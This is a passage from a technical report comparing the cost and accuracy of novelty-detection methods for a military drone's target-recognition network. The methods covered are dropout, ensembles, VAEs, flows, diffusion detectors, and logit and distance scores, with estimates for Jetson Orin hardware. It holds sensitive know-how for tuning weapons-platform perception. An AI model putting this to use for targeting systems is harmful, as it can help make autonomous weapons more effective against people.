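A single Orin Nano could not draw 67 W. That figure is for five modules, each running one ensemble member. They would finish in 30 ms but add weight and cost. Rey and colleagues measured a lower energy on an Orin Nano, 0.21 J per pass, which reduces the five-member total to about 32 W. That is still above the module's highest capped power mode of 25 W.

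The extra delay matters more when the software waits for several flags before it aborts. In the earlier example, a drone that waited for three flagged frames in a row and took a second to swerve needed 22 m. If one module runs five ensemble members in sequence, three results take 450 ms and the drone needs 29 m. With thirty dropout passes, three results take 2.7 seconds and it needs 74 m. A missile at 250 m/s would travel 37 m during a single five-member check and 225 m during thirty dropout passes.

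The faster modules in the previous section would reduce the delay but not remove the problem. If the Orin Nano 2 halves the time per pass, a five-member ensemble will take 75 ms. A vehicle's AGX Orin, at an estimated 7.5 ms per pass, would take 37.5 ms, just over the frame budget for one camera. Checking one frame from each of six cameras would take it 225 ms.

### Whether the passes can run side by side

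Gal and Ghahramani point out that dropout passes can run at the same time, and say they then take no longer than one ordinary pass. That requires a processor with enough idle capacity. An Orin Nano may have some, because YOLOv8n runs on it at far below the chip's rated speed. Processing five copies of an image together could therefore take less than five times as long as processing one.

Measurements on other hardware suggest the saving may be small. *U-SEG* (2026) covers segmentation, where a network labels individual pixels instead of drawing boxes. Its run times on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, rose roughly in proportion to the number of samples. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) states that the time for methods such as Monte Carlo dropout grows linearly with the number of passes, and that the delay is often too long for real-time uses such as autonomous driving.

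A CPU has even less idle capacity. Klein timed LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, on three ARM processors. After a compiler had tuned the network for each batch size, 100 images took 9 to 13 times as long as 10. A novelty detector that moved its extra passes to the CPU would therefore save little time by grouping them. None of these tests ran YOLOv8n on an Orin, so the cautious assumption for that combination is that five passes take five times as long as one.

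Memory is unlikely to prevent parallel passes on a Jetson if the network is small. The first layer of YOLOv8n turns a 640 × 640 image into 16 maps of 320 × 320 values, about 3.3 MB at 16-bit precision. Thirty copies would take about 100 MB of the Orin Nano's 8 GB. Memory is a tighter limit on microcontrollers, which often have less than a megabyte. The comparison in *TCUQ* (2025), which covers novelty detection on such chips, marks ensembles that did not fit as "out of memory".

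### Repeating only the last layers

Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation when dropout is applied only in the later layers of the network. The layers before the first dropout layer produce the same result on every pass, so the computer can run them once, store the result and repeat only the rest. An ordinary ensemble cannot do this because its members share no layers, although some variants share weights.

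If one full pass takes time t and a fraction f of it comes after the first dropout layer, then T passes take:

time = t × (1 − f + T × f)

For the 30 ms network, the result depends strongly on f:

| Share of the time that repeats | Ten passes | Thirty passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 ms | 900 ms |
| 10% | 57 ms | 117 ms |
| 1% | 32.7 ms | 38.7 ms |
| 0.3% | 30.8 ms | 32.6 ms |

Thirty passes fit into a 33 ms frame only if the repeated part takes about 0.1 ms or less, and even then almost no time would be left for tracking and steering. A single small layer at the end of a classifier might be that fast. Gal and Ghahramani's digit classifier used dropout only before its last fully connected layer, which they describe as the usual placement in image networks.

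*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) compares several placements of dropout in networks for classification and object localisation. Dropout can go just before the output, directly after the backbone, or throughout the head, the part of the network that turns the backbone's features into classes and boxes. All three require less computation than dropout in both the backbone and the head.

Repeating only the last layer saves compute but makes novelty detection less sensitive. If the backbone gives an unfamiliar vehicle almost the same features as a familiar one, the repeated passes will produce almost the same spread of answers for both. Dropout in the backbone, by contrast, might produce different features from pass to pass.

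### Adding either method to an object detector

Monte Carlo dropout needs a network that contains dropout, and many do not. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give residual networks, a family that includes ResNet-18, as an example. Ensembles can use these networks without changing their design. If a network already has dropout, its developer can use Monte Carlo dropout without retraining.

Adding dropout to a network that lacks it requires retraining and can reduce accuracy. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025), which applies the method to simulated particle paths, cites earlier evidence that dropout worsens predictions. A larger network can compensate. In *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition* (2023), Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues widened every layer by a factor of √(1/(1 − r)), where r is the share of units that dropout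 switches off. At r = 0.5, this doubles the number of weights and roughly doubles the arithmetic in each pass, so thirty passes need about sixty times as much arithmetic as one pass of the original network.

Monte Carlo dropout also needs new random numbers on every pass. Deployment software usually removes dropout from a trained network because it has no effect in normal use, so the developer would have to put it back. On an Orin NX, the developer also needs to check whether the fixed-function accelerator can generate random numbers. If it cannot, the CPU can choose which units to switch off and supply that choice as an extra input, and the accelerator can then apply dropout with a simple multiplication.

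The developer of an ensemble has to train and test every member, and repeat this whenever new field images arrive. A five-member ensemble would increase each of Scaleout's YOLOv8n updates from 10.7 to 53.5 MB.

Both methods are also harder to use with object detectors, because the disagreement formula compares several predictions for the same object. The number of boxes and their positions can change from pass to pass, so the software has to match the boxes that belong to the same object. Matching them by overlap works for a lone tank in a field but can confuse two trucks parked side by side. The developer also has to decide how to score a vehicle that appears in only three of five passes, since the other two give no class probabilities for it.

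Combining the results also takes time. *U-SEG* covers three ways of merging repeated segmentations, one of which took only a fraction of the time of the other two.

Systems that pass each box to a separate classifier can avoid the matching problem, because the object detector runs once and only the classifier runs several times on each box. However, the amount of computation rises with the number of objects. A frame with eight vehicles would need 40 classifier passes for a five-member ensemble, and the check would be slowest in the most crowded scenes. It would also miss any unfamiliar object that the detector had not put a box around.

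### Qendro and colleagues' measurements

In 2021, Qendro and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout with 3, 5, 10 and 30 passes against ensembles with 3, 5 and 10 members. They ran the tests on two older NVIDIA modules, the Jetson TX2 and the Jetson Nano. The Jetson Nano has 4 GB of memory and is an earlier, slower product than the Orin Nano. They used five-layer networks on two sets of motion recordings and one of spoken commands.

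The researchers' own method, which needs a single pass, took 9 to 19 ms per input, at most 20% longer than the ordinary network. Monte Carlo dropout took about 20 to 28 times as long as their method, and ensembles took 2 to 8 times as long. Energy use followed a similar pattern.

Dropout was probably so much slower than ensembles because it used more passes. If the single-pass method takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, then thirty dropout passes should take 25 times as long as that method, three ensemble members 2.5 times and ten members 8.3 times. Those values are close to the reported ranges, which is consistent with running time growing in proportion to the number of passes.

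When an ensemble had more than five members, the Jetson Nano began to rely heavily on swap space, slow storage that stands in for memory. Five-layer networks have few weights, so the software that ran them probably took up much of the memory. The same limit may not apply to an Orin Nano, which has twice as much memory and may run leaner software. The timings also excluded the time to load a network, so an ensemble would be even slower if its members did not all fit in memory.

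Using fewer passes saved time but lost much of the benefit. Qendro and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is large when a network gives confident wrong answers. On the first set of motion recordings, the ordinary network scored 42.1:

| Passes or members | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 4.1 | not tested |

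On the second set, ten dropout passes reduced the penalty only from 12.4 to 8.4, while thirty reduced it to 2.3. The recordings contained familiar activities with added noise, so the figures indicate how well each method lowers confidence in wrong predictions on known classes, not how many passes it takes to detect a new class.

### One pass with means and variances

The single-pass method calculates the effect of dropout instead of sampling it. For each value inside the network, the software keeps a mean and a variance. Suppose a unit has the value 2, dropout keeps it half the time, and the next layer multiplies it by 3. The result is 6 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean is 3 and its variance is 9. For an input with mean μ and variance σ², a probability p of being kept and a weight w, the general rule is:

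mean = μ × p × w

variance = [(μ² + σ²) × p − μ² × p²] × w²

At each convolution layer, the software adds up the means and variances of the inputs separately, and adds a fixed bias to the mean. It then uses a formula to calculate how a ReLU unit changes the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution, and passes both numbers to the next layer. At the end, each logit has a mean and a variance. The software draws random logits from these distributions, applies softmax to each draw and averages the results. It repeats only this last step, which handles just a few numbers.

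The calculation assumes that the values in a layer vary independently and follow bell curves. Neighbouring values in an image usually rise and fall together, so the estimated variances can be wrong. The method requires no further training, but the network must already have been trained with dropout.

Its low overhead may not carry over to well-optimised software. Klein tested a related single-pass method, in which the weights have means and variances, using LeNet-5 and batches of ten images. Before tuning, it took about three times as long as the ordinary network on two ARM processors, the Cortex-A72 and Cortex-A76. Compiler tuning made the ordinary network nine times faster but the single-pass method only two to two and a half times faster, so the single-pass method then took 13 times as long as the ordinary network on one processor and 11 times as long on the other. Max pooling, which keeps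 the largest of several neighbouring values and is trivial in an ordinary network, was one of the slowest parts.

Klein also reports that this method was 119 times as fast on the Cortex-A72 as drawing 30 random samples, which took 1,196 ms. But the sampling ran in a research library, while the single-pass method used the compiler. If drawing the random weights added no time, 30 passes of the tuned ordinary network would take about 23 ms, compared with 10 ms for the single-pass method. On that estimate, most of the 119-fold gain came from better software.

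### Newer hardware

Klein reports that a ten-member ensemble of LeNet-5 networks takes 81.7 ms on the Cortex-A72 and 25.5 ms on the Cortex-A76, the processor in the Raspberry Pi 5. One network takes 8.2 ms and 2.5 ms. For every network and processor in the comparison, the ensemble takes ten times as long as a single network, to within rounding. This regularity suggests that Klein may have multiplied one network's time by ten. If so, the ensemble figures are not independent evidence that running time grows in proportion to the number of networks.

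These times are for batches of 128 tiny images, so a ten-member ensemble takes only about 0.2 ms per image on the faster processor. An ensemble can therefore be practical when its members are small enough. However, YOLOv8n needs about 15,000 times as much arithmetic per image as LeNet-5.

Timings of either method on an Orin module are hard to find, so the 150 and 900 ms estimates for Scaleout's drone can't be checked directly. A developer could get a better figure by timing the recognition network on the intended module, first with one copy of an image and then with a batch of five. The test should use the power mode planned for flight and run long enough for the module to heat up.

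## Why are generative density models expensive, and what does the expense buy?

A generative density model learns what the training images look like so that it can measure how well each new frame matches them. It runs as a second network beside the recognition network and doesn't help find targets, so all of its running time is extra. On Scaleout's drone, it would have to share the roughly 3 ms left in each frame with tracking and steering.

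The extra computation makes the novelty check independent of the recognition network. A density model needs no labelled images and can examine the whole frame, including objects the detector missed. Researchers mostly use variational autoencoders, normalising flows and diffusion models for this check.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. The code is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the image, so the network can rebuild an image well only if it has learned the patterns such images share. It therefore tends to rebuild unfamiliar images poorly.

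For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises:

loss = reconstruction error + β × Σ ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the image and its rebuilt copy. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the code and a standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The developer chooses the sum's weight, β. A number in the code with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one with mean 3 and variance 1 adds 4.5.

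Either part of the loss can serve as the novelty score. The reconstruction error requires both the encoder and the decoder, but the divergence requires only the encoder. Leaving the decoder off the platform saves about half the arithmetic, because the decoder usually mirrors the encoder layer by layer. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, measured one VAE of each type on a workstation CPU. The one with a decoder took 12.5 ms per image and 47 MB of memory, and the one without took 6.9 ms and 14 MB. Part of the difference in memory comes from the length of the latent code, which was 1,024 numbers in the first and 30 in the second.

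The saving grows if the detector decodes each image several times. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) drew ten random codes from the encoder's means and variances, decoded all ten and compared each result with the original image. At the workstation speeds above, one encoding and ten decodings in sequence would take about 63 ms.

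Cai and Koutsoukos also tried a network with no decoder, called deep support vector data description (SVDD). It is trained to map all training images close to one central point, and the novelty score is the distance from that point. In a simulated emergency-braking task, this distance separated light rain from heavy rain better than the VAE's reconstruction error did. The VAE reconstructed fine detail poorly. In one run under familiar conditions, its score rose because it could not reproduce a speed-limit sign accurately.

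### Normalising flows

A normalising flow passes an image through a series of reversible layers until its values resemble random draws from a bell curve. Unlike a VAE, it gives the exact probability density of the image under the model, through the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here f is the network and p_z is the density of the bell curve. The last term, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around the image. If f doubled a single value, an interval of width 1 would become one of width 2, so the density before the doubling would be twice the density after it.

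Calculating the volume term for an arbitrary network would be very slow, because it involves the effect of every input value on every output value. Flows avoid this with coupling layers. Each layer leaves half the values unchanged and feeds them to a small network, which calculates a scale and a shift for each value in the other half. The volume term is then the sum of the logarithms of the scales. The flow rearranges the values between layers so that all of them eventually change.

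Flow models need a lot of compute and memory because they must be reversible. A layer that discarded information could not run backwards, so every layer has to keep as many values as the image contains, which is 1.2 million for a 640 × 640 colour image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cut down Glow, a well-known flow model, to fit on one GPU, and their largest test images had only 3,072 values, 400 times fewer.

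### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to recover original images from copies mixed with random noise of varying strength. To score a new image, the detector adds noise to it, runs the network and measures how far the result is from the original. Each pass covers only one noise strength and one random sample of that noise, so most detectors need many passes.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, timed six of these detectors on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card far more powerful than an Orin module. They processed one image at a time, and they averaged the AUROC over 12 pairs of familiar and novel image sets:

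| Detector | Passes per image | Time per image | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 s | 0.771 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 s | 0.838 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 s | 0.817 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 s | 0.897 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 s | 0.784 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 s | 0.784 |

Even the fastest took 150 ms, more than four times the frame budget.

DUO, the paper's own method, is as fast as DiffPath despite needing almost 20 times as many passes, because nearly all of its passes can run at the same time, whereas each DiffPath pass depends on the one before. That advantage would shrink on an Orin Nano, which has much less capacity for parallel work. If each pass took an optimistic 1 ms and the module ran them in sequence, DUO would need about 200 ms per image.

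### VAE detectors on a Raspberry Pi

Feng and colleagues give a rare comparison of density models on a small computer. They tested the two VAEs described above, which came from earlier work on self-driving cars, and a third VAE that they designed. Their model first calculates optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the scene from one frame to the next, and then encodes horizontal and vertical motion separately instead of encoding the images directly.

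| Score | Workstation | Raspberry Pi 3B+, 32-bit | Pi with Edge TPU, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 12.7 ms | 347 ms | 492 ms |
| Latent code | 7.2 ms | 231 ms | 21 ms |
| Latent code of motion | 7.6 ms | 149 ms | 58 ms |

Only the plain latent-code detector, in its 32-bit form, was the same on the workstation and the Pi, and it took 32 times as long on the Pi. The motion detector used seven consecutive frames on the workstation but only two on the Pi, where the full version took about half a second. The reconstruction detector also changed, because the conversion software could not handle the pooling layers that linked its encoder to its decoder. Removing those layers roughly doubled its memory use to 101 MB.

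The 8-bit networks ran on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator connected to the Pi by USB, so the speed-up comes from both lower precision and an extra chip. The reconstruction detector became slower because the accelerator could not run most of the decoder's layers. Those layers ran on the Pi's CPU, and sending intermediate results back over USB took more time than the accelerator saved. Feng and colleagues concluded that this detector was not deployable on the Pi and Edge TPU. For the motion detector, calculating optical flow on the CPU took more than half of the remaining 58 ms.

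These figures date from 2021 and come from an old board processing images of 120 × 160 pixels, about a twentieth of the pixels YOLOv8n receives on a Jetson. The plain latent-code network spent 10.7 ms of its 21 ms on the accelerator, which is rated at 4 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The Orin Nano's original dense rating is five times higher, which would cut the 10.7 ms to about 2 ms if speed rose in proportion, though small networks seldom achieve that. An Orin module also avoids the delay of a USB link, because its processors share memory. A small VAE without a decoder is therefore the density model most likely to fit on a drone, and pruning or distilling it could shrink it further.

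The motion detector must wait for seven frames, which adds a delay that faster hardware cannot remove. At 30 frames a second, they span 200 ms, in which a drone at 20 m/s flies 4 m. Using two frames avoids most of that delay but lowers precision, the share of flags that are correct. Feng and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of novel cases and found that precision for dangerous movements, such as a car cutting in, fell from 79% with seven frames to 37% with two. For simulated rain, it fell from 100% to 41%.

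### When unfamiliar images look more probable

Density models can also rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones, a problem that a faster computer would not solve. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on each of two image collections and tested each model on a collection it was not trained on. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a more probable image.

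| Training images | Familiar test images | Novel images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the gap adds up to a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher for the house numbers. A detector that flagged only improbable images would accept almost all of the house numbers.

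The same thing happened with VAEs and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, and when the training images were celebrity faces or ImageNet photographs. Stopping training early did not prevent it. In the reverse test, however, Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term in Glow's formula, which was higher for the house numbers. But the problem remained in flows they modified to give every image the same volume term. In those flows, they traced it to the model's curvature and to the location and spread of the pixel values. House numbers have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they sit near the middle of the range, where the model's density is high. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure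 as most likely when the new data is "simpler" than the training set.

In a simplified example, a model treats each of 3,072 pixel values as an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a novel image's pixel values have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5, the logarithm of its density is higher than that of a typical image drawn from the model by about 0.375 per value, or 1,152 in total.

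*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) explains the same effect geometrically. In a d-dimensional bell curve, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all random draws fall in a thin shell, called the typical set, about √d standard deviations from the centre. With 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55 standard deviations. An image at the centre has the highest possible density but looks like nothing in the training set.

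Fog, haze or empty sky could produce the same error aboard a drone, because images of them contain little detail. Feng and colleagues found that artificial fog considerably lowered the entropy of driving images, while rain barely changed it.

### Corrections to the likelihood

One remedy is to flag images with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. This typicality test adds almost no computation. In results that Barkley and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the novel set. But its AUROC was only 0.55 when the novel set was CIFAR-100, a case of near novelty, like an unfamiliar vehicle among familiar ones.

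Another remedy corrects for an image's simplicity, which software can estimate from the size of the compressed file. Results from Barkley and colleagues suggest that this can merely reverse the failure. A diffusion model's uncorrected likelihood, which took 1,000 passes to compute, had an AUROC of 0.09 when CIFAR-10 was familiar and house numbers were novel, and 0.99 when the roles were swapped. After the correction, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.08.

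Feng and colleagues used image entropy instead and adjusted the score only when an image was simpler than the average training image. This raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.94 on a test with handwritten characters. In driving tests, with the threshold set to catch 95% of novel images, the adjustment raised precision from 63% to 79% for fog added to real scenes but did not improve it for fog added to simulated ones.

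The remaining corrections need several models or repeated sampling. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) trains an ensemble of density models and lowers the likelihood of images on which they disagree. Another method subtracts the likelihood under a second density model that has learned only background patterns. Feng and colleagues considered both methods potentially too slow for small computers, since the ensemble approach used five models or 16 samples per image. The extra computing doesn't guarantee a good result. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and house numbers as novel, Barkley and colleagues reproduce figures of 0.14 for the ensemble and 0.06 for the background model, both far worse than chance.

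### How accurate diffusion detectors are

Many diffusion detectors use reconstruction error instead of likelihood, but this can fail in a similar way. Javid and colleagues proved that the average difference in error between novel and familiar images has two parts. One reflects how poorly the model fits the novel images and always raises their error. The other depends on how easy each group is to denoise, and it can increase or reduce the difference.

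Suppose the training data consists of points at −1 and +1, and a novel point lies at 0. Heavy noise hides which of the two positions a point came from, so the network's best estimate is close to 0. The novel point then has almost no error, while the familiar points have an error of about 1.

DUO therefore also measures how much the values inside the network change when it nudges the noisy image slightly in each of 32 random directions. In the example, the change would be large at 0, where a small nudge determines which familiar point seems more likely. This measurement takes two passes per direction at each of three noise levels, which accounts for 192 of DUO's 197 passes.

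This gave DUO the best average in the comparison, 0.897, but its results varied widely between image sets. It perfectly separated celebrity faces from all three other sets. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, its AUROC was 0.66 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.54 for faces, barely better than chance.

The cheapest diffusion detector of this group is SCOPED, from Barkley and colleagues. It calculates the ratio

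T = ‖s‖² / κ

where s is the slope of the log density at the image and κ is its curvature. For images in the typical set, T should be close to 1. At each noise level, this takes one forward pass and one further calculation that costs about as much as a pass. The standard version uses two noise levels, so it needs the equivalent of four passes. That is few for a diffusion model, but each pass runs through a denoising network that is usually much larger than YOLOv8n.

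Barkley and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.892 for SCOPED over nine pairs of image sets. Javid and colleagues measured an average of 0.803 over the same nine pairs and 0.756 over all 12 of their pairs, which include three with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set. The two papers' results differ even more for DDPM-OOD, a detector based on reconstruction error. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the novel set, its AUROC is 0.39 in one paper and 0.94 in the other.

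Differences in training data and image preparation could explain such gaps. Barkley and colleagues used one model, trained on celebrity faces, for every pair. They also resized the images so that both sets were equally blurred, because a difference in sharpness would make novel images easier to spot. One paper's ranking of diffusion detectors is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on a drone's camera.

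Using a single model for several image sets would at least avoid retraining when the mission changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) does this with medical scans, keeping the same diffusion model for each new set and fitting only a simple statistical description of the scores on familiar images. The choice of training data still matters, because the model has to learn features useful for all the sets.

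### Tests on driving scenes

Driving scenes resemble a military vehicle's view more than small photographs do, and VAE detectors have worked on them when the familiar test frames came from the same source as the training images. Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 emergency stops, including 92 in which the rain became heavier than any in the training data. In one of those 92, the recognition network misjudged the distance to the car ahead by almost 9 m, and the two cars collided. The detectors raised very few false alarms and flagged the rain in less than a second on average. These results may be optimistic, because Cai and Koutsoukos had searched for settings that would keep the delay below 25 frames and false alarms below two, apparently on the same 200 runs. They also used a desktop graphics card and smoothed the VAE's scores over time, which reduces false alarms but adds delay.

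A change of scenery hurt detection far more. Feng and colleagues trained detectors on either simulated or real driving scenes and tested them on the other. The detectors had to tell ordinary frames from frames with rain or dangerous movement. For the two older VAEs, which process the images directly, six of the eight AUROC values were around or below 0.5, because the new scenery made even the ordinary frames different from the training data.

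The older VAEs' scoring of every frame as novel was therefore partly justified, but such scores do little to help detect failures. If a drone moved from farmland to a ruined town, a detector that reacts mainly to the background could not identify the frames the recognition network would get wrong.

The seven-frame motion detector lost at most 0.064 of its AUROC on the unfamiliar scenes, because optical flow removes most of the background's appearance. Optical flow also removes the appearance of vehicles, so the detector would probably miss an unfamiliar type of tank that moved like a familiar one.

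## What do the lightweight detectors compute, and what does it cost?

The lightest novelty detectors calculate a score from numbers that the recognition network already produces in its single forward pass, so they need no second network or repeated passes. Researchers call these post-hoc scores because a developer can add them after training without changing the network. A detector can use two sets of numbers from a classifier such as ResNet-18: the 512 features that the backbone computes from an image, and the logits, one per class, that the last layer computes from those features.

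### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the highest softmax output, or maximum softmax probability. The maximum logit leaves out the softmax step and uses the largest raw class score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a third option, the energy score:

E = −T × ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zⱼ is the logit for class j, and T is a constant, usually 1. A familiar image should have low energy, but a high maximum softmax and a high maximum logit. These invented logits for tank, truck and car show how the three scores differ:

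| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear match for one class | 5, 1, 0 | 97.6% | 5 | −5.02 |
| Poor match for every class | −5, −9, −10 | 97.6% | −5 | 4.98 |
| Weak preference for one class | 3, 2, 1 | 66.5% | 3 | −3.41 |
| Equal match for two classes | 5, 5, 0 | 49.8% | 5 | −5.70 |

Softmax can't tell the first two images apart, but the other two scores separate them easily. Liu and colleagues derive the exact relation for T = 1:

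ln(maximum softmax) = E + maximum logit

For both images the right-hand side is −0.02, because the energy and the maximum logit change by 10 in opposite directions and their sum stays the same. In a real example from the same paper, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The last row shows a different problem. A familiar vehicle that could belong to either of two similar classes gets a low softmax confidence, so a softmax detector flags it as novel. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that this happens often when a network has hundreds of classes, some of them nearly alike. For a network trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, switching from maximum softmax to maximum logit raised the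 average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the two scores performed almost equally, at 0.901 and 0.902. A drone that recognises three kinds of vehicle would probably gain little from the switch, unless two of them look alike.

Energy and maximum logit usually give similar rankings. With K classes, the negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most ln K, which is 3.8 for 45 classes.

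Logit scores work if the network responds more strongly to what it has learned than to anything else. Training encourages this by raising the correct class's logit on the training images, which lowers their energy. But ordinary training doesn't include novel images, so it does nothing to keep their energy high. An unfamiliar armoured vehicle with tracks and a turret could produce the logits 5, 1, 0 and pass all three checks.

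Images unlike the training data can also produce large logits. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on noise made only of extreme high and low pixel values, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.79, worse than the 0.89 for maximum softmax probability.

The second row of the table may also be less typical of novel images than it looks. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar and novel images often have similar average logits, but that novel images have a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. The third row fits that description, and all three scores rank it as more novel than the first. The paper's score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the largest logit and the rest. It is 4.5 for both the first and second rows and 1.5 for the third, so it would miss an image that, like the second row,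 matches every class poorly.

The energy score's measured gain over maximum softmax is uneven. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, Liu and colleagues found that energy reduced the share of novel images accepted from 51% to 33% across six novel image sets. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the sets. Briefly retraining the network to give high energy to a large collection of extra images cut the share accepted to 3.3%. Retraining doesn't add to the running time, but the score is then no longer purely post-hoc, and the developer has to find extra images that resemble what the platform will meet.

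### Distances between features

Another group of scores ignores the logits and asks how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far they are from the average of each class, relative to how much the features normally vary:

d² = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. Suppose a class has two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the average by 2 on the first feature alone has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. An image that differs by 2 on the second alone has a distance of 4, because familiar images rarely differ that much on that feature.

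The method assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud around its average. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class statistically and found that they did not follow that shape. If the training images show trucks from directly above and from the side, for example, the features could form two separate clusters, with the class average between them, where there are no trucks. The method would then treat a novel object whose features fell near that average as familiar.

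Sun and colleagues therefore compare each image with stored training examples instead of averages. They scale every list of features to length 1 and use the distance to the k-th nearest stored example as the novelty score:

r = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = features / ‖features‖

Without the scaling, they found that the method performed poorly on a standard classifier. They tested it on a ResNet-18 with 512 features and 50,000 stored CIFAR-10 images, using k = 50. The table gives the percentage of novel images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones:

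| Score | House numbers | Textures | Places365 scenes | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 59.7 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Mahalanobis distance and energy have nearly the same average but fail on different images. The Mahalanobis detector flags most of the house numbers as novel but misses most of the scenes, so a developer who tested it only on house numbers would badly overestimate its performance.

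Nearest-neighbour search works only if the backbone places novel images far from the stored ones. It may not do so if the novel images differ only in details that were irrelevant to the network's training task. Sun and colleagues retrained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The average share of novel images accepted as familiar fell to 11%, but it was still 39% for novel images from CIFAR-100, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10.

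The detector can also flag rare classes that the network has learned. If the training set holds only 30 images of a certain vehicle and k is 50, the 50th nearest neighbour must belong to another class, so the detector would tend to flag that vehicle as novel. Military image collections are likely to contain such classes, so k has to be no larger than the number of training images in the rarest one.

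### Scores from altered activations

ReAct and ASH change the features before the last layer turns them into logits, then calculate the energy score from the new logits. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) classes both as mixed methods because they need the features as well as the outputs.

ReAct caps unusually large feature values, typically at the 90th percentile of values on familiar images. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. A familiar image with features 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 has a logit of 2.4, while a novel one with 0.5, 0.8 and 6 has a logit of 7.3 and so looks far more familiar. With a cap of 1, the familiar image still has a logit of 2.4, but the novel one's drops to 2.3. The method relies on novel images producing a few extreme values, so it doesn't help detect a novel vehicle whose features all stay in the normal range.

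ASH does almost the reverse, setting most of an image's features to zero, starting with the smallest, and keeping or rescaling the rest. It assumes that a trained network's features are highly redundant, so a familiar image should keep most of its evidence after the cut. For example, a familiar image might have two large features, 4 and 3, and eight of 0.1, for a total of 7.8. If ASH keeps only the top two, the total is still 7. A novel image with ten features of about 0.75 starts at about 7.5 but falls to about 1.5. However, the novel image that ReAct caught, with its single feature of 6, would keep most of its logit under ASH. An unfamiliar vehicle with one very recognisable part, such as a long gun barrel, might produce that pattern.

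The two methods make different assumptions about which features are misleading, and which features actually mislead depends on the network. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) notes that many existing detectors perform worse when moved to another network design. Djurisic and Liu also worked on ASH, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. A developer who replaces the recognition network should retest the novelty score and reset its threshold.

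### Counting the operations

The cost of each score depends mainly on the number of features, classes and stored examples. For 512 features, 45 classes and 50,000 stored examples, the counts are:

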